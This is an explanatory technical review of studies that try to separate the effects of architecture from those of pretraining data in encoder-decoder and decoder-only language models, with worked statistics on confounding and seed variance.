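Two models with the same architecture can also behave differently. On Indian-accented English, Whisper Medium added words amounting to 1.5% of the correct transcript, while Whisper Large v3 added 9.6%.

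Whisper's training data may be part of the reason it invents text, since that text often resembles subtitles. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) found that Whisper's internal vectors clearly separate speech from other sounds, even when it produces confident text for both. Whisper therefore has the information it needs to leave the transcript empty when there is no speech, and further training might teach it to use that information.

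### Architecture or pretrained parts?

Transcription is one of the most constrained ways to rewrite an input, so by the textbook rule, encoder-decoder models should be clearly better at it. Whisper and the leading open model of March 2026 fit that prediction, but the matched experiments do not.

In the experiments by Lam and colleagues, improving the encoder mattered far more than changing how the decoder accessed it. The larger Conformer encoder and its CTC loss lowered the cross-attention model's error rate in the other languages by 4.1 points and raised its score for translation into English by 4.1 BLEU. Adding machine translations of the English transcripts to the training data raised English-to-German scores by more than 2 BLEU in both designs. With this added data and Conformer encoders, the best scores were 28.15 for the in-sequence model and 28.02 for the cross-attention model.

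These models were small and had no pretrained language model. Lam and colleagues left pretrained language models out partly because developers have no established way to connect one to a speech encoder through cross-attention. Large in-sequence recognisers may therefore be accurate because of the language model they contain, and a cross-attention design might use that model just as well.

Training data can also matter more than architecture. On GigaSpeech's test recordings, Yang and colleagues' CTC recogniser, trained on speech of the same kind, had an error rate of 10.41%. Whisper Large v3, which has a decoder but was trained on other material, had an error rate of 11.25%.

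A speech recogniser can also learn from text without a pretrained decoder. *Enhanced Hybrid Transducer and Attention Encoder Decoder with Text Data* (2025) reports that training a recogniser on both speech and additional text reduced its errors by 5% to 10%. In *Text-Utilization for Encoder-dominated Speech Recognition Models* (2026), training only the decoder on extra text mostly didn't help, and results improved slightly only when the encoder was trained on the text too.

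## How far can pretraining data and architecture be separated as causes?

Released encoder-decoder and decoder-only models differ in too many ways for their scores to isolate the effect of architecture, but experiments that change one factor at a time can measure it. In several of these experiments, changing the training text affected scores more than changing the architecture did, though few of the experiments include an encoder-decoder model. The effect of architecture can also depend on how much text the model trains on, and when it does, neither data nor architecture accounts for a fixed share of the difference in scores.

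### T5 and LLaMA differ in more than architecture

Testing T5, an encoder-decoder model, against LLaMA, the first of Meta's decoder-only Llama models, would not isolate the effect of architecture, because the two models also differ in other ways.

| | T5 | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | encoder-decoder | decoder-only |
| Release | 2019 | 2023 |
| Training objective | span corruption | causal language modelling |
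| Training text | C4, a collection of cleaned web pages | web pages, code, books, Wikipedia and scientific papers |
| Tokens processed | about 1 trillion | 1 to 1.4 trillion |
| Share of tokens predicted | about a fifth | all |
| Position encoding | learned adjustments for relative distance | rotary embeddings |
| Parameters | 60 million to 11 billion | 7 to 65 billion |

Xue (2023) lists most of these differences in a blog post and attributes the gap between open models of the two families to all of them together. Some bear directly on the textbook rule. For example, when Raffel and colleagues built C4, they removed every page with a curly bracket to keep out code. If LLaMA writes better code than T5, the training text is an obvious explanation.

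Even a purpose-built comparison normally has to choose between equal parameters and equal compute, but *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (2023) describes a way to match both using mixture-of-experts models. Some layers in these models contain several feed-forward networks, called experts, and each token passes through only one or a few of them. Adding experts therefore raises the number of parameters but hardly changes the compute per token.

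The researchers trained three models on C4 with span corruption. The encoder-decoder model was clearly better than an ordinary decoder-only model, but a mixture-of-experts decoder with about as many parameters as the encoder-decoder did almost as well. With data and objective fixed, most of the encoder-decoder model's lead therefore seems to have come from its extra parameters. The researchers conclude more broadly that the families behave differently more because of their training objectives than because of their architectures, but this experiment did not vary the objective.

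### Six models and a seventh

Two possible causes are confounded when they always occur together. For example, architecture and pretraining data would be confounded if every encoder-decoder model were trained on corpus A and every decoder-only model on corpus B.

| Model | Family | Corpus | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | encoder-decoder | A | 65 |
| 2 | encoder-decoder | A | 66 |
| 3 | encoder-decoder | A | 67 |
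| 4 | decoder-only | B | 59 |
| 5 | decoder-only | B | 60 |
| 6 | decoder-only | B | 61 |

The encoder-decoder models average 66 and the decoder-only models 60. A regression could try to divide the 6-point gap between family and corpus:

predicted score = 60 + a × (1 if encoder-decoder, otherwise 0) + c × (1 if corpus A, otherwise 0)

The best fit requires only that a + c = 6. Family could account for all 6 points or for none. The encoder-decoder design could even lower the score by 4 points while corpus A raises it by 10. All these solutions predict the same scores, so the data can't be used to choose between them. A hundred more models with the same two pairings would give a more precise total but no information about how to divide it between family and corpus.

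Now suppose that someone trains a decoder-only model on corpus A and it scores 64. This model differs from models 4 to 6 only in its corpus and from models 1 to 3 only in its family, so both effects can be estimated:

c = 64 − 60 = 4

a = 66 − 64 = 2

Both estimates depend heavily on one new model. Scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1 point, so each estimate has a standard error of √(1 + 1/3), or about 1.2 points. The corpus effect is more than three standard errors from zero, but the family effect is less than two and could be due to chance.

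The calculation also assumes that family has the same effect on both corpora. Training an encoder-decoder model on corpus B would test this. If it scored 62, the assumption would hold. If it scored 57, the encoder-decoder design would gain 2 points on corpus A but lose 3 on corpus B, so family would have no single effect. Statisticians call this an interaction. The results of Wang and colleagues show a large interaction between architecture and objective, since span corruption greatly improved their encoder-decoder model after tuning but made their causal decoder slightly worse.

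### A reading test in isiXhosa

*MzansiText and MzansiLM* (Lombard, Mawere and colleagues, 2026) compares models on South African languages. Its results on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, include two large instruction-tuned models from different families.

| Language | Aya-101, encoder-decoder, 13B | Llama 3, decoder-only, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| isiXhosa | 65.9 | 41.3 |
| isiZulu | 64.9 | 42.9 |
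| Setswana | 63.6 | 41.4 |
| Afrikaans | 81.7 | 88.9 |
| English | 86.1 | 93.2 |

Lombard and colleagues conclude that encoder-only and encoder-decoder architectures are still more viable for some languages. But Aya-101's developers trained it to follow instructions in 101 languages, while Meta trained Llama 3 mainly on English. The ranking of the two models reverses in English and Afrikaans, which training languages explain much more easily than architecture does.

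MzansiLM partly breaks the usual pairing of architecture and training data, because it is a decoder-only model with 125 million parameters trained on all eleven official written languages of South Africa. After tuning on a task that turns structured data into isiXhosa sentences, it scored 20.7 BLEU, compared with 16.8 for an encoder-decoder model more than four times its size and 8.9 for Aya-101. But it scored far below the encoder-decoder models at writing isiXhosa headlines. These mixed results give little support to a general advantage for either family in these languages.

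### Ninety-two models, all decoder-only

Released models vary in many more ways than the six in the example, so comparing a large enough collection might separate some of the causes. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) gathered 92 pretrained models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, released between 2019 and 2024. They recorded each model's design features, such as the number of layers and the type of position encoding, and its data features, such as the number of tokens and the shares of web text, code and books.

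Many developers don't publish what their models trained on, so the researchers also had each model generate several thousand texts without a prompt and used another language model to sort them by type. When they checked this method against published data, the estimated share of web text had a correlation of 0.92 with the true share.

They then trained a decision-tree-based predictor to estimate a model's benchmark scores from these features. They tested it on held-out models and compared it with a predictor that used only parameter and training token counts. The extra features reduced the prediction error on every benchmark, by between 3% and 28%. The largest reduction was on LAMBADA, where the average error fell from 9.5 to 6.9 points. These percentages measure the improvement in the predictions, not the share of a model's performance that design and data account for.

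The numbers of parameters and training tokens had a large influence on every task. Of the other features, the share of code in the training text stood out. Models with more than 20% to 25% code did better on HumanEval, a programming test, but worse on several tests of everyday language and reasoning. A share of 15% to 25% seemed to be the best compromise. The type of text also had narrower effects. For example, models whose unprompted writing resembled web pages tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

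To check the patterns, Liu and colleagues trained 460-million-parameter models on different data mixtures, using 10 billion tokens for each model. About 8% code was best for language tasks alone, and 15% to 25% was best for language and code together. The results for web text and TruthfulQA matched the patterns less well.

Design features related to size, such as the width of the vectors, had the most influence. The type of normalisation and the position encoding also mattered on some tasks. After correction for publication bias, rotary embeddings were associated with a gain of 1.5 points and RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation, with a gain of 2.3. The corrected gain associated with grouped-query attention, which saves memory by sharing keys and values, was 3.4 points, but this estimate is uncertain.

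Liu and colleagues consider these effects modest, but they are as large as many of the gaps between encoder-decoder and decoder-only models in matched comparisons. Differences in data may also explain part of the effects. The researchers adjusted for the numbers of parameters and tokens, but developers adopted these features in the same years that they got better at filtering training text. The researchers acknowledge that such trends could affect their results.

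The study can't estimate the effect of architecture family, because all 92 of its models are decoder-only.

An earlier survey, *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022), included both families. It tested more than 350 models, among them T5, BART and GPT-2. Most were tuned on SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia, and the survey measured how much their performance fell on 15 other sets of questions. Among models tuned to mark the answer in the passage, family made no difference to this drop. However, as Awadalla and colleagues point out, the models had different pretraining texts, so an opposite effect of data could have cancelled an effect of architecture. The result also concerns how well a skill transfers to new material, and two families could transfer equally well but start from different scores.

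### Changing the corpus or the architecture

Researchers can avoid confounding by training the models themselves and changing one thing at a time. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs on the Line*, using more than 6,000 saved versions of models. For each version, they compared the loss on ordinary text with the loss on the correct answers to test questions. Versions saved at different points in one model's training formed a smooth curve.

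Changing the training corpus greatly shifted the whole curve relating loss on ordinary text to test results, while replacing Llama with Mamba, which uses a running summary of the text instead of attention, hardly shifted it. Two models with the same training text and the same loss on ordinary text should therefore get similar test results, even if their architectures differ. One architecture may still need less compute than another to reach that loss.

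If this also held for encoder-decoder models, neither family could have much of an advantage on particular tasks once both predicted text equally well. It probably doesn't hold before instruction tuning. Zhang and colleagues' 8B encoder-decoder model predicted text about as well as their 4B decoder-only model but scored 8 points lower in zero-shot tests. Those two models differed in training objective as well as architecture, whereas all the models in *LLMs on the Line* predict the next token.

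Models that share this objective can make very similar word-by-word predictions. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained three architectures (a transformer, Mamba and the recurrent network RWKV) on the same text, with six random seeds each. From early in training, any two models' log-probabilities for the same words had a correlation of at least 0.93. The frequency of words and short phrases, together with similarity to the context, explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions, so much of this agreement may come from easy regularities. Models could agree on these and still differ on the rarer words that decide whether an answer is right.

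### Sentence embeddings with little and much pretraining

A sentence embedding is a single vector that represents a sentence's meaning, which search systems use to find texts with similar meanings. Developers used to make embeddings with encoder-only models, but many now adapt large decoder-only models. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the decoders' success comes from their architecture or their pretraining.

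The researchers trained encoders and decoders from random weights, matching their parameter counts, vocabulary and training text. The encoders learned to restore masked words and the decoders to predict the next token. They also took decoders of the same sizes that had already been trained on about 10 trillion tokens. They then gave all the models the same further training, which moved the vectors of related sentences closer together. The table shows average scores on tests such as search, classification and judging similarity.

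| Language and size | Encoder, 10–20 billion tokens | Decoder, 10–20 billion tokens | Decoder, 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, 0.5B | 62.07 | 57.13 | 62.81 |
| Japanese, 1B | 63.51 | 61.50 | 66.36 |
| English, 0.5B | 53.66 | 52.12 | 56.54 |
| English, 1B | 54.77 | 52.93 | 57.56 |

For the smaller Japanese models, the encoder beat the matched decoder by 4.94 points, but the pretrained decoder beat the encoder by 0.74 points. The order was the same in the other three comparisons, though the encoder's lead over the matched decoder was smaller and the pretrained decoder's lead over the encoder was larger. A ranking of published embedding models would put the decoders first, and readers could easily credit their architecture.

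Pretraining mattered more than the choice of model here, but the pretrained decoders had processed 500 to 1,000 times as much text as the others. In an English comparison with equal amounts of text, an encoder did nearly as well as a decoder that had trained on about four times as much. The pretrained decoder also wasn't better at every task. In Japanese search at 0.5B parameters, it scored 55.5 and the encoder scored 61.1.

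The amount of pretraining text is only part of the explanation. Okada and colleagues adapted two other English decoders, one pretrained on 18 trillion tokens and one on about 100 billion. The one trained on less text did at least as well. It came from a project that added instructions and answers to the pretraining text, so the content may have made up for the smaller amount.

This study's comparison of encoders with decoders combines several differences. The two kinds of model had different objectives, layer designs and pretraining attention masks, although the decoders switched to bidirectional attention for the embedding stage. Both kinds have a single stack, so the results apply only indirectly to encoder-decoder models, which have two.

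### What trillions of tokens change

The embedding study covers encoders pretrained on little text and decoders pretrained on either a little or a lot, but no encoders pretrained on trillions of tokens. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) trained encoders with 150 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 8.8 trillion tokens.

Their loss fell throughout, but their scores on language-understanding tasks stopped improving after 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Their scores on search tasks had already levelled off at the first measurement, after 275 billion tokens. The researchers also tested the larger encoder and a decoder, SmolLM2 1.7B, on multiple-choice questions at several points in pretraining. After instruction tuning, the decoder did better the longer it had been pretrained, while the encoder levelled off as it had on the other tasks.

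If decoders benefit from trillions of tokens and encoders don't, the better architecture depends on how much text is available. But the comparison with SmolLM2 isn't matched, because another team trained that model with more parameters and different data, and changed the mix of text between stages of training. Its late improvement could come from better text in the later stages. The multiple-choice format may also favor a model that has learned to continue text.

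An encoder that levels off after a trillion tokens has trained on 50 to 100 times as much text as the encoders in the embedding study. With that much pretraining, an encoder might overtake the pretrained decoder again, so the 0.74-point lead doesn't show which kind of model is better when text is plentiful.

Park and colleagues also found that advice from small experiments can fail at this scale. Studies with 10 to 100 billion tokens had recommended masking a larger share of words in larger models. When models trained until their scores levelled off, masking fewer words gave better classification at every size, while masking half was best for search. Masking more words had looked better for classification because models learn faster that way. Matched comparisons of encoder-decoder and decoder-only models could mislead in the same way if one family learns faster at first.

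### Random seeds, tuning and starting weights

Two training runs of the same design on the same text don't give the same scores. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and repeated runs with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the training text. Scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, 3 on BoolQ and 1 to 3 on other tests of the same kind. On a test of extracting facts from documents, they varied by up to 9 points. The variation was similar when the order of the text was fixed and only the starting weights changed.

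Averages over several runs are more reliable. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard error of

s × √(2/n)

If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, a 1-point difference between the two families reaches two standard errors only with eight runs per family. Most comparisons have one run of each model, so small differences on single tests are weak evidence. A difference that recurs at several sizes or on many tests is more convincing.

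Longer training can also reveal small effects. In a follow-up from November 2026, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Some had Canon layers, which add to each token's vector a weighted sum of its own values and those of the three tokens before it. In earlier runs with 100 billion tokens, variation between random seeds had mostly hidden the benefit. With a trillion or more, every transformer with Canon layers had a higher average score across 13 tests than every transformer of the same size and training length without them.

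The follow-up makes it possible to compare this benefit with those of other choices, all for transformers with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. The first two rows are Nvidia's measurements. The averages cover ten tests in the first three rows and 13 in the last.

| Change | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Training on Nemotron-CC instead of FineWeb-Edu | 7 |
| Training on Nemotron-CC instead of DCLM | 3 |
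| Allen-Zhu's training of a plain transformer instead of Nvidia's | 2.5 |
| Adding Canon layers | 0.8 |

The choice among the three corpora, all filtered collections of web text, mattered several times as much as the change of design. Even two teams' versions of the same kind of model, trained on the same data, differed by more than the improvement from adding Canon layers. Allen-Zhu attributes that gap to a careful search for the best learning rates. A researcher who tunes a new design more carefully than the one it is compared with can therefore make it look as though architecture caused the difference.

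The stopping point of training also matters, because scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, changed by 2 to 3 points between consecutive checkpoints. Allen-Zhu therefore compared whole training curves instead of final scores.

Using the same seed doesn't guarantee that two architectures start from the same weights. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment that removed part of the attention mechanism to test whether this changed the benefit of a data treatment. The program drew random numbers in a different order for the smaller design, so 53 of the 140 sets of weights that the two models shared started with different values. After the researchers copied the shared weights across, the estimated interaction between architecture and data went from −0.69 to +0.07, which was indistinguishable from zero. Encoder-decoder and decoder-only models can share only some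 of their weights, so repeated runs are a more practical safeguard for them than copying weights.

### Tests that hide differences

Two designs can also appear equal because the test is too similar to the training text. In *How Does Sequence Modeling Architecture Influence Base Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models?*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, Mamba and several related designs in two ways. In one, they trained the models on a mixture of web pages, scientific papers, code and other sources, and tested them on the same mixture. Designs with the same training loss had nearly the same test loss.

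In the other, they trained the models only on web pages and tested them on scientific papers, code and a question-and-answer site. This time, designs with the same training loss performed differently on these texts by a clear margin, and transformers with full attention did best. There were no significant gaps in few-shot tests of the 1.3-billion-parameter models, so a standard benchmark table would not have shown the difference.

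This qualifies the finding in *LLMs on the Line* that architecture hardly matters at equal loss. Both studies compared transformers with Mamba, but Lu and colleagues tested on kinds of text they had deliberately left out of training. Neither study included encoder-decoder models, though Lu and colleagues' method would suit them well. Researchers could train encoder-decoder and decoder-only models on web pages alone, then compare them on, for example, legal contracts or program code.

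An average over many tests can also hide differences. In Allen-Zhu's follow-up, several designs that replace attention with a running summary matched or beat plain transformers on the 13-test average. But these designs all did worse than transformers of the same size at finding a person's birth year among 500 tokens of unrelated text. The standard tests mostly measure knowledge stored in the weights, which such designs acquire easily. Encoder-decoder and decoder-only models with the same average could likewise have opposite strengths, as the results on ANLI and ARC suggest.

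### What each kind of study can identify

The four main kinds of study are listed here from the weakest to the strongest evidence about the effect of architecture.

| Study design | What tends to differ along with family | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard | training text, objective, size, tuning and date | which released model does best on a test |
| Regression over released models | choices that developers usually make together | which features go with higher scores, if enough models break the usual pairings |
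| Conversion of a trained model | further training, often a new objective and more parameters | what the whole conversion does to a particular model |
| Matched training from scratch | either parameters or compute, and often the objective | the effect of architecture with a given corpus, objective and size |

A leaderboard is the right source for someone who only wants to choose a model, but it is a poor guide to whether architecture or pretraining data caused the differences in scores. Adding more models doesn't help if architecture and data are paired in the same way in all of them. A regression can adjust for recorded differences, but developers seldom publish everything that matters about their data, and few recent large models are encoder-decoders.

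Conversions rank higher because the original and converted models share most of their training. But the converted model also trains for longer, and Google's check on the effect of the extra training provides little information about individual tasks.

Matched training from scratch gives the clearest evidence about architecture, provided that the models share an objective, which the Ettin pairs do not. Even with a shared objective, the result can depend on which objective is used, as shown by Wang and colleagues and by the masked diffusion results in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*.

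The large matched comparisons of text models each used one pretraining corpus, C4 for Wang and colleagues and RedPajama for Zhang and colleagues, so they can't show whether the effect of model family depends on the corpus. A fuller experiment would combine two families, two corpora and two objectives that both families can use, such as prefix language modelling and span corruption. With eight runs of each combination, it would need 64 models, as many as Allen-Zhu trained. At the prices in that study, training 64 models with 1.3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each would cost about a million dollars. Adding a mixture-of-experts decoder would let researchers match parameters and compute at the same time.
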